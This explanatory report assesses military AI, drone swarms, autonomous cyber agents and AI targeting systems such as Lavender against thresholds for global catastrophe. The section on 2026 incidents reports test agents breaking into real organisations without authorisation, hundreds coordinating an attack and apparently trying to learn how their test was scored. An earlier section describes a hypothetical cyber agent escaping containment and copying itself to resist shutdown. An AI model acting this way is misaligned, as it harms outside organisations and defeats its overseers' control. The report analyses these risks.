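# Military AI and catastrophic risk, compared with the risk from AI surveillance

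## What do military AI, surveillance AI and catastrophic risk mean?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, planning, intelligence, cyber operations or command. Surveillance AI is artificial intelligence that identifies, tracks or profiles people or objects from collected data, whoever uses it. Researchers worry that either could contribute to a catastrophe on the scale of a world war or worse. They worry mainly about killing and escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict) from military AI, and about the power that surveillance AI gives to whoever holds the data. The terms overlap because "military" describes the user and "surveillance" describes what the software does, so an army's program for spotting tanks in satellite photographs is both.

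Militaries use AI mostly for tasks other than firing weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) lists logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber defence and attack, early warning, missile defence and autonomous vehicles among the common uses, and cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that most applications will be in areas such as logistics and training. During the first Gulf War, the US military planned its logistics with a program called DART. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

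Only some military uses of AI matter for catastrophic risk. AI in a weapon can steer it, recognise a target or choose one. AI used for targeting turns sensor data into possible targets. A decision-support system offers assessments, targets or options to a human who formally decides, and Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports that several countries already use such systems in military operations. AI in a warning system can help to judge whether a signal is an incoming attack. In cyber operations, AI looks for weak points in the enemy's networks or one's own. In command, it helps to move information up to leaders and orders down. When the weapons are nuclear, AI used in command becomes part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders.

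Surveillance AI is used to identify, track and profile. Identifying means matching a face, a number plate or a radar return to a known person or type of object. Tracking means joining separate sightings into a path. Profiling means inferring from movements, contacts or messages what somebody is or may do next. A police force and an air force can use much the same model for these tasks, and Garcia notes how easily armed forces can adapt civilian facial recognition and predictive analytics.

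### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The US Department of Defense (2018) names the steps find, fix, track, target and engage in its joint doctrine on dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that turn up during an operation. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference guide from The Lightning Press, gives "assess" as the sixth step.

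| Step | What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A drone films a wood, and software flags a long vehicle under the trees | Surveillance |
| Fix | A second sensor gives the exact position, and an analyst confirms that the load is rockets and not timber | Surveillance |
| Track | Software follows the truck as it drives off among other traffic | Surveillance |
| Target | Officers decide whether to attack, check who is nearby and choose a weapon | Decision |
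| Engage | A crew fires a missile, which homes in on the truck | Force |
| Assess | The drone looks again to see what the missile did | Surveillance |

Four of the six steps are surveillance and only one applies force. Only that step kills people, but its result depends on the others. If an analyst mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, an accurate missile will kill the lorry driver. In a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification of the target in the "fix" step, so in dynamic targeting, avoiding the wrong target depends heavily on a surveillance step. The "target" step is neither surveillance nor force, and it is where decision-support systems are mostly used.

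People wanted to automate all this before the current wave of AI. Around 2000, *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to connect its many sensors and develop an automatic way to judge what they found.

### Who chooses the target

A weapon's autonomy depends on who picks the target, and when. A person steers and fires a remote-controlled weapon, from any distance, but AI can still help a good deal. When assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's top nuclear scientist, in November 2020, the operator of the machine gun was more than 1,000 miles away. Maas and colleagues recount that AI reportedly corrected for a delay of over a second and a half in the controls, which let the operator hit a moving target. A human chose the victim and fired, but the shots would probably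 have missed without the software.

When a human must approve each strike, often called having a "human in the loop", the machine may search for, recognise and suggest targets, but it attacks only what a person has selected. The Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. The category includes missiles that home in by themselves on a target the operator chose. It also lets the operator select a "specific target group" all at once, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is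 unclear whether a human selected those targets.

Human supervision, or a "human on the loop", means that the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. This suits defence against a salvo of incoming missiles, when there may be no time to wait for an operator's approval. The Department of Defense exempts some of these systems from its most senior review if they target objects, not people. It still classes them as autonomous weapons, which is reasonable because an attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

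A fully autonomous weapon doesn't need a human to watch it. An autonomous weapon is generally defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the term covers both supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The person who activates it may not know what it will hit, or when or where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026. Just Security gives two examples. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to hunt and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous munition after its deployment in February 2025, can reportedly complete the whole chain without an operator.

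A drone that uses AI therefore need not be an autonomous weapon. The AI may fly it, keep it on course when jamming cuts the radio, or finish the dive onto a target that a pilot picked. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields inside Russia, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and prioritise targets by computer vision, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack. Without that rule, the same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon, with no change to its hardware. A weapon can also be autonomous with little or no AI. A landmine goes off without anybody choosing its victim, although the Department of Defense excludes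 mines from its policy on autonomous weapons.

Claims about battlefield use are hard to check from outside. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters in Libya fully autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes that, and a photograph of the wreckage would not show whether the drone had acted autonomously.

Loose use of the word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, but many drones have human pilots, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says the command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. People disagree less about the core idea than the quarrel over words suggests. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three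 campaign groups describe autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, which is close to the Pentagon's own wording. The main dispute is over how much human judgement to require. US policy asks for "appropriate levels", a phrase that American diplomats defended in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting.

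Being "in the loop" is also weaker than human control, which means a person's real ability to understand, approve, change or stop a use of force. An officer who approves every strike but has only ten seconds for each decision may control very little, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An unpublished April 2026 revision of US doctrine, reviewed by Bloomberg News, describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report. This would shift the human role from approval to supervision, which gives the distinction some urgency. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does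 not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with the revision's description of future systems.

Rules on autonomous weapons also leave out much of military AI. The 2023 US policy excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, and Just Security says it is unclear how the policy would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders.

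### Catastrophe, extinction and lost futures

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, currently a little over 800 million people. This is a very high threshold. By the usual estimates, the Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. Many authors set a lower threshold. Maas and colleagues cite an early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, for whom 10,000 deaths might be too few and 10 million would be enough. Their own threshold is one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a span of minutes to several years. A war that killed five million people on three continents would meet that threshold but fall short of one-tenth of humanity by a factor of about 160. Two estimates of "catastrophic risk" may therefore not be comparable if they use different thresholds.

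Extinction is the death of everyone. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, distinguishes between the deaths of millions or billions, the extinction of humanity, and the "unrecoverable loss of our potential". One of these can happen without the others, so the more lethal technology does not necessarily have the worse possible outcome. A nuclear war might kill two billion people and leave survivors who rebuild over some centuries, which would be a global catastrophe but perhaps not an existential one. Lock-in, a political order so stable that it can no longer be reversed, might be existential with comparatively few deaths, and it is the main fear about AI surveillance.

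### Direct causes, risk factors and a rough product

An AI system is the direct cause of a catastrophe if its own operation kills people. A swarm of autonomous weapons that destroyed city after city would be a direct cause, though Maas and colleagues doubt that such swarms could reach even their one-million threshold in the near term. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it alone. For example, warning software that falsely reports an attack leads to deaths only if leaders believe the report, order a launch and have warheads to launch. Founders Pledge is referring to this kind of influence when it calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power and nuclear war.

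"Risk factor" can sound like the lesser charge, but a small push on a very large hazard may cost more lives on average than a weapon that kills directly and never kills many. A simple product gives an idea of the size:

added risk = change in the chance of war × chance that the war turns nuclear × share of people killed

In an example with invented numbers, military AI raises the chance of a great-power war in a given decade from 5% to 6%, one in ten such wars turns nuclear, and a nuclear war kills a fifth of humanity. The added expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 0.02% of humanity, which is about 1.6 million deaths. That average reflects an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills 1.6 billion people.

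The product is useful mostly for showing which factor two people disagree about. But it holds the second and third factors fixed, and AI in warning or command systems could easily change them. If AI also raised the chance of a war turning nuclear from 10% to 15%, the total risk in the example would rise from 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001 to 0.06 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.0018. This increase of 0.0008 is four times what the simple product gives. The formula also omits deaths in a war that stays conventional, launches in peacetime after a false alarm, and lock-in, which may not require a war. It gives the same answer for a war certain to kill a fifth of humanity and a war with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, though only the second could end the species. The first factor can also be negative, since AI that gave leaders a more accurate picture of a crisis might make war less likely.

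### How the field came to military AI

Research on global catastrophe grew out of the fear of nuclear weapons, decades before anyone used the term. According to Maas and colleagues, when researchers in the field turned to AI, they mostly worried about future systems that would match or exceed human abilities, developed outside the armed forces and not properly under control. They looked at military technology mainly for analogies, such as how lessons from past arms control might apply to governing advanced AI.

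The debate on autonomous weapons ran separately, at the UN from 2014, and focused much more on law and human dignity than on death tolls. That began to change when campaigners presented drone swarms as potential weapons of mass destruction, as in the Future of Life Institute's "Slaughterbots" films of 2017 and 2021. Maas and colleagues then distinguished the risk that autonomous weapons could themselves cause mass deaths from the risk that AI could contribute to nuclear war, and judged the nuclear risk to have significantly higher potential for catastrophe. Founders Pledge likewise advised donors to prioritize strategic risks, including those to nuclear stability, over a ban on "killer robots". By 2026, the Global Challenges Foundation's report on threats to humanity had a separate chapter on military decision-making, in which Garcia names the integration of AI into nuclear command and control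 as the gravest risk.

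## Could autonomous weapons alone cause a global catastrophe?

Armed drones alone probably couldn't kill a tenth of humanity. That would take billions of drones, and Ukraine, which has expanded production faster than almost anyone, makes several million a year. A death toll of one million seems much more plausible. Autonomous cyber weapons are harder to judge because software, unlike drones, can copy itself, but the weakest part of the case for worrying about them is the claim that disabling computers would cause mass death.

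### One operator, any number of drones

With most weapons, using more of them takes proportionally more people. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) contrasts autonomous weapons with Kalashnikovs, a million of which can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them. Once nobody has to steer or supervise each weapon, one person can launch ten drones or a million.

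Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, sets out the argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, that could kill a person at close range. He imagines factories making these very cheaply and a shipping container holding a million of them, though he admits this scenario is speculative. Russell thinks armies would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time, and could send three drones if one seemed too few. If the failures are independent, all three fail less than once in a hundred attempts. They wouldn't be independent if a closed door or a net stopped the first drone, since it would probably stop the other two as well.

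Russell also worries that a swarm could kill selectively, targeting every male between 12 and 60 in a city or the members of one religious group, while leaving the buildings standing and no radiation. A government could gradually increase the killing from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas any use of a nuclear weapon crosses one. The NZ Herald quotes him as calling autonomous weapons "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons". His argument doesn't fully support that claim. It suggests that swarms would be easier to obtain and more tempting to use, but a large nuclear warhead can still kill far more people than any swarm yet built.

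Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who studies drone swarms, wants governments to classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he argues that few things limit a swarm's size once its drones can share information and make decisions. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. If each of those 2,018 had carried a bomb, he says, they could certainly have caused mass casualties. However, flying in formation is easier than finding people who are hiding.

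His second reason is that a swarm can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He and Russell, who fears that swarms would be too selective, could both be right. Software may be able to sort people by rough visible features long before it can tell whether an injured soldier is still fighting, and an attacker who wants to kill a whole category of people only needs the first ability.

Kallenborn's threshold for "mass destruction" is also low. He mentions one or two thousand casualties, and says a swarm could exceed any such number. One can accept this and still doubt that swarms could kill a million people, let alone 820 million. He adds that the harm would depend heavily on the setting, since defenders may have counter-drone systems and states might hang nets everywhere if such attacks became common.

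### Limits on a swarm

Maas and colleagues base their doubts about swarms partly on cost. They use the physicist Anthony Aguirre's suggestion that a "slaughterbot" might cost as little as $100. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. They give estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads. They conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so".

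Because nuclear weapons are cheaper, a nuclear power has good reason not to bother with swarms, but a government that can't get fissile material can't choose the cheaper weapon. Maas and colleagues concede that swarms might compete with nuclear weapons because drone makers depend less on materials under international control.

Size is a harder problem to solve. A 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million drones would get 67 cubic centimetres each, roughly a cube with four-centimetre sides. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across, because of the computing and power they had to carry. About 1,800 of those would fit in the container if each were packed in a box 15 centimetres deep. Special low-power chips could shrink the drones to a few centimetres, according to the same article, but Maas and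 colleagues doubt that very small drones could do much more than reconnaissance, given their limited power, range, processing and payload. If the drones had to fly 20 kilometres and carry a useful explosive charge, the container would hold far fewer than a million.

Later events have weakened their argument about production. They cited a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But they also noted that people bought around five million consumer drones in 2020, and that a catastrophe could become possible if that whole industry switched to weapons. They expected that a state preparing for war with an equal might expand production quickly, which is roughly what happened in Ukraine.

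### The arithmetic, and Ukraine

A simple calculation shows how large a swarm would have to be:

drones needed = deaths × drones used per death

Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and every ten drones kill one person. Both numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Killing a million people would then take 10 million drones and $10 billion. Killing a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, would take 8.2 billion drones and $8.2 trillion. The table compares this with Aguirre's assumptions and with a long-range case, in which each drone costs $50,000, one in ten arrives, and each drone that arrives kills one person.

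| Assumptions | A million deaths | 820 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a drone, ten drones per death | 10 million drones, $10 billion | 8.2 billion drones, $8.2 trillion |
| Aguirre: $100 a drone, two per death, cost doubled for delivery | 2 million drones, $400 million | 1.64 billion drones, $328 billion |
| Long range: $50,000 a drone, ten per death | 10 million drones, $500 billion | 8.2 billion drones, $410 trillion |

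The costs in the last column differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so much of the disagreement about swarms is about whether the $100 drone will ever work. If it does, cost won't stop an attacker, but the attacker would still have to build 1.64 billion drones and get them within reach of people on every continent.

Ukraine's experience gives some idea of what scale of drone production is realistic. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, about 900 times as many. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies through video goggles.

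Estimates for 2026 vary a lot, partly because officials often quote capacity rather than output. In January, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). President Zelensky has since spoken of 10 million drones a year, with 20 million to come, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) gives lower estimates from independent analysts, of roughly 4 million air and sea drones in 2025 and 5 or 6 million in 2026. Deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency have grown faster, to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).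 But one agency's purchases can grow faster than the country's output.

On the analysts' numbers, the 10 million drones in the first row are about two years of Ukrainian production, so production limits alone no longer rule out a million deaths. Killing a tenth of humanity would take 8.2 billion drones, which Ukraine would need more than 1,300 years to build at 6 million a year, or 410 years at 20 million. A coalition of industrial powers might build them ten or even fifty times faster, but it would still need years of open preparation.

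The guess of ten drones per death is fairly close to the Ukrainian record, though it may slightly overstate how lethal the drones are. Molloy puts Ukrainian use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, or at least 2.4 million in total. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results*, counted 819,737 strikes confirmed on video that year, of which nearly 240,000 killed or critically wounded Russian personnel. That is about ten drones for each person killed or critically wounded, or about twenty per death if half of those people survived. However, many of the drones were aimed at vehicles and equipment, so a force that attacked only people might need fewer drones per death. The count also comes from one side in the war, and TechRadar notes that such figures are hard to verify independently.

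Individual hit rates are consistent with this picture. A drone operator who served in Ukraine wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% when it includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or interference. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it takes an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones to disable one heavily protected Russian armoured vehicle.

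Drones are less effective against distant targets. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, on Ukrainian attacks deep inside Russia. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones, costing $20,000 to $80,000 each, at a well-protected target, about 10 arrive. They carry so much fuel that their explosive charges have to be small, and the damage is often negligible.

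Russia's long-range attacks on Ukraine also cast doubt on the idea that a larger drone swarm will overwhelm air defences through numbers alone. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that on days with 100 to 200 drones, 40% to 50% of them hit something. In some of the largest and deepest attacks, the rate fell to 5%. Size may not be the cause, because the deepest attacks also have to pass the most defences. But if numbers alone were enough, the largest attacks should still have had the highest hit rates.

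None of this shows what a surprise attack on an undefended city would do. Soldiers in Ukraine expect drones, and many have nets, shotguns or jammers. Civilians in a market have none of these, so the first hour of such an attack might kill far more people per drone than drone attacks at the front do. The drones would probably kill fewer people on the second day, because people would stay indoors. Most FPV drones also need a pilot for much of the flight. Full autonomy would remove that need, which is the change Russell is worried about, but it would not increase the drones' range or payload, or help them get through walls.

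A long war might reach a million casualties without any single dramatic attack. *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) gives the ministry's count of about 167,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded in roughly the first half of 2026. Added to the 2025 figure, that makes more than 400,000 people in about eighteen months, from one side's drones in one war. A drone war between great powers, fought in several regions, could conceivably pass the million-death threshold that Maas and colleagues use, though it would then be hard to attribute the catastrophe to the autonomous weapons rather than to the war itself.

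### Terrorists, power plants and poison

Small groups are a separate worry because those that want mass casualties but can't build a nuclear bomb might use drones instead. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that the war in Ukraine has made it easier for violent extremists to copy coordinated swarms and fast attacks with first-person-view drones. Maas and colleagues accept that a terrorist swarm could kill a large number of people, but they doubt that any such group could prepare a global attack unnoticed. This seems right, because even a group that could hide 500 drones in a barn couldn't hide ten million.

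Drone swarms could do more harm if, as researchers have suggested, they were used to spread chemical, biological or radiological agents, or to attack nuclear power plants, shipping canals and internet hubs. A contagious disease would spread on its own, so the number of drones would no longer matter. The pathogen would then cause the catastrophe, and drones would be one of several ways to release it. Maas and colleagues point out that attacks on infrastructure don't seem to require autonomous weapons. They leave open whether swarms could be used for genocide or mass repression inside a country, where the government controls the territory and doesn't need long range or surprise.

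### Cyber weapons that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, base their argument on the fact that a program can be copied to any computer that can run it, while each additional drone has to be manufactured. A military AI cyber agent, as they define it, is an AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations entirely by itself. They argue that researchers have overlooked these agents because people who worry about losing control of AI mostly think about a future superintelligence, while people who study the ethics of military AI mostly think about physical weapons. They compare a physical weapon that escapes control to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, a limit that doesn't apply to a program.

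They expect governments to build these agents for two reasons. The first is to coerce rivals by threatening their electricity, fuel and water. The second is that an agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Competition would then push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

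Control of an agent could fail during deployment, or earlier if the agent escapes from the network where it is being developed. In Dubber and Lazar's scenario, the agent copies itself to machines in many countries and divides its model among them, with spare copies of each part. If defenders shut down some of the machines, the rest restore what was lost. Defenders couldn't be sure they had removed the agent until they had found every fragment, and Dubber and Lazar think that removing it completely might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Meanwhile, the agent would keep attacking the kind of targets it was designed to attack.

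When they wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent. They argued that AI tools could already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack, but that the tools were weakest at making independent decisions in the final stage. They described a reliable system to direct the whole operation as only "a technical possibility."

Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that such agents will be too brittle to work without people. They argue that computer networks are easier for a machine to read than a battlefield, because network traffic follows fixed protocols. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt. The worms show how far simple code can spread, but they are weaker evidence about AI agents, because a worm of a few hundred kilobytes runs on almost any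 computer and a large AI model doesn't.

The size of the model is also the main reason to doubt that an agent could survive in hiding. Dubber and Lazar admit that splitting a model across distant machines makes it slow and harder to hide, though they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states might solve within a few years. They answer the objection that defenders would notice such large transfers by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without prompt detection. But unlike stolen data stored on a disk, a working copy of a model has to keep using someone else's processors and electricity, and the owner may eventually notice the higher bills.

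The last step, from infrastructure failure to mass death, gets the least attention. Dubber and Lazar say that attacks on infrastructure could kill many civilians, but they don't estimate how many. Without electricity, water pumps would presumably stop and sewage would back up. Filling stations couldn't pump fuel, so lorries would stop delivering food, and hospitals would lose power when their generators ran out of fuel. A few days of this would probably kill some people, mainly the sick and the very old. Several months of it across a whole country could kill a large share of the population through thirst, disease and hunger.

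So the death toll depends mostly on how long the failure lasts and how many countries it reaches. Engineers can often run equipment by hand or reinstall its software, and unaffected countries can send help. Suppose a failure lasting months killed one in ten of the people it affected, which is another invented number. It would have to affect everyone on Earth to kill a tenth of humanity. Power and water systems differ between countries and even between towns, and hundreds of millions of people already have little reliable electricity. An agent that adapted to each system might overcome some of these differences, but nobody has shown that one could disable systems everywhere at once and keep them down while crews tried to repair them.

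Dubber and Lazar use the legal scholar Richard Posner's broad definition of catastrophe, which has the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, with roughly 230,000 deaths, near its lower end. They don't claim that a cyber agent would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. A cyber agent that caused a disaster comparable to the tsunami is much more believable than one that killed that many.

Their proposed defences would mostly be worth having even if the scenario never happened:

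- Governments should keep these tools away from proxy groups and avoid leaks, and researchers should weigh the risks before releasing models that can attack networks by themselves.
- Defenders should develop AI that spots unusual behaviour in critical systems, along with ways to trap or disable an agent once they find it.
- Operators should divide their networks so that one breach doesn't spread, and keep manual controls and paper records.

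The manual controls look like the best value, because they shorten an outage whatever caused it. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that much of this is old advice, which operators have often neglected because of its cost or because they trusted their existing defences too much. Dubber and Lazar don't expect a ban on cyber weapons to work, because governments can't prove what they hold without revealing the flaws that the weapons exploit, and because code spreads more easily than uranium.

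### AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Events in 2026 have weakened the objection that such agents are too brittle. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

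The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get into real organisations without being told to, and that hundreds of them can cooperate to do it. They also show that experienced developers can fail to contain their own agents, which makes an escape from a military laboratory more plausible. But none of these agents was a military weapon, and the intrusions are not known to have killed anyone or cut off anyone's power or water. The incidents also don't show that an agent can keep running from copies elsewhere after its owner has shut down the original, which is the ability that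 matters most to Dubber and Lazar.

The response to the July attack was fairly slow. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The week's delay mattered less because OpenAI could still contain the agents, but it would be a long head start for software that could copy itself.

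## How do AI targeting systems turn surveillance into strikes?

AI that helps people choose targets has probably contributed to more deaths so far than fully autonomous weapons have. These systems search surveillance data for people or places that resemble known targets and pass them to officers, who may spend hours or only seconds checking them. Mistakes have reportedly killed families at home, but even the highest death tolls are far below a tenth of humanity. Targeting matters to catastrophic risk mainly because a strike could draw a powerful state into a war, whether it hits the wrong place or the intended person.

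### One target, from collection to strike

Suppose an army is looking for a man who builds rockets. His phone connects to nearby masts, a traffic camera films his car, a drone films his workshop and a satellite photographs the lorries outside. Software then matches the phone number, number plate and address to one person, which is called fusion. Analysts used to spend most of their day on this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven as saying that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

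The software can pick out possible targets in two ways. It can recognise an object, as when the Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around a vehicle in drone video. It can also score a person by how closely his contacts, movements and habits resemble those of known fighters. If the resemblance is close enough, the person, or a place such as his workshop, goes onto a list of proposed targets, a step called nomination.

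People then review the proposal. In the American process, as Defense One (2026) describes it, a specialist matches the target with a munition, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the list into orders for the units that will attack. Maven can also rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen.

Surveillance begins to turn into an attack when a target is nominated. Until then, the same data could lead to an arrest, closer monitoring or no action. After nomination, the remaining questions are whether and how to strike.

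Israel's killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 followed most of these steps. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), which carries a Financial Times investigation, reports that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked. Algorithms added the guards' addresses, shifts and routes to work, and whom they usually protected. It is hard to say how much the algorithms contributed, because Israeli doctrine required two senior officers to confirm independently that Khamenei was there, and the CIA had a human source. The account relies largely on unnamed officials.

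Iran had installed those cameras for its own use. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* notes that some cameras now analyse faces themselves, and that an intruder could tap the output of a system built to identify dissidents or enforce hijab rules. A surveillance system that a government builds to watch its own citizens may therefore also help its enemies find targets.

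### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed public account of software that selects people as targets is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call. It relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that the army's Lavender software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

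About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, he could have approved the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks.

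Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a flagged man entered his family home, and the air force then bombed the house. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Many mistakes came from phones, since a militant might have given his to a son or a brother.

The Israeli military denied most of this in a statement that The Guardian published in full (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It said that it does not use AI systems to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

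The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of an Israeli military AI centre gave in 2023. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He also said that people make the final decisions. So some kind of scoring system very probably existed, but the claims about the error rate, the 20-second check and the near-automatic approval still depend on unnamed witnesses.

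Their accounts also don't fully agree. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after only a week or two, about when others say Lavender's lists first received automatic approval. If both are right, Lavender may have caused far fewer deaths than the 37,000 figure suggests, because people on the list were not necessarily bombed.

Israel is more open about Gospel, a system that proposes buildings as targets. In November 2023 the military confirmed that it used Gospel to produce targets quickly, as +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based targeting centre produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas people had once produced 50 a year for Gaza. The centre's rate was about 730 times as high. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and found that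 they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### What a 10% error rate means

With a fixed error rate, the number of mistakes grows with the length of the list:

people wrongly flagged = people flagged × share of flags that are wrong

| People flagged | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 37,000 | 1,850 | 3,700 | 7,400 |

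Lavender's reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged 3,700 people. An army that chose a few dozen commanders by hand could have had the same error rate and wrongly selected only a handful. The software could be right about more than 99.8% of Gazans who weren't militants and still be wrong about one in ten of the people it flagged, because militants were rare and even a tiny error rate across a large population produces many false matches.

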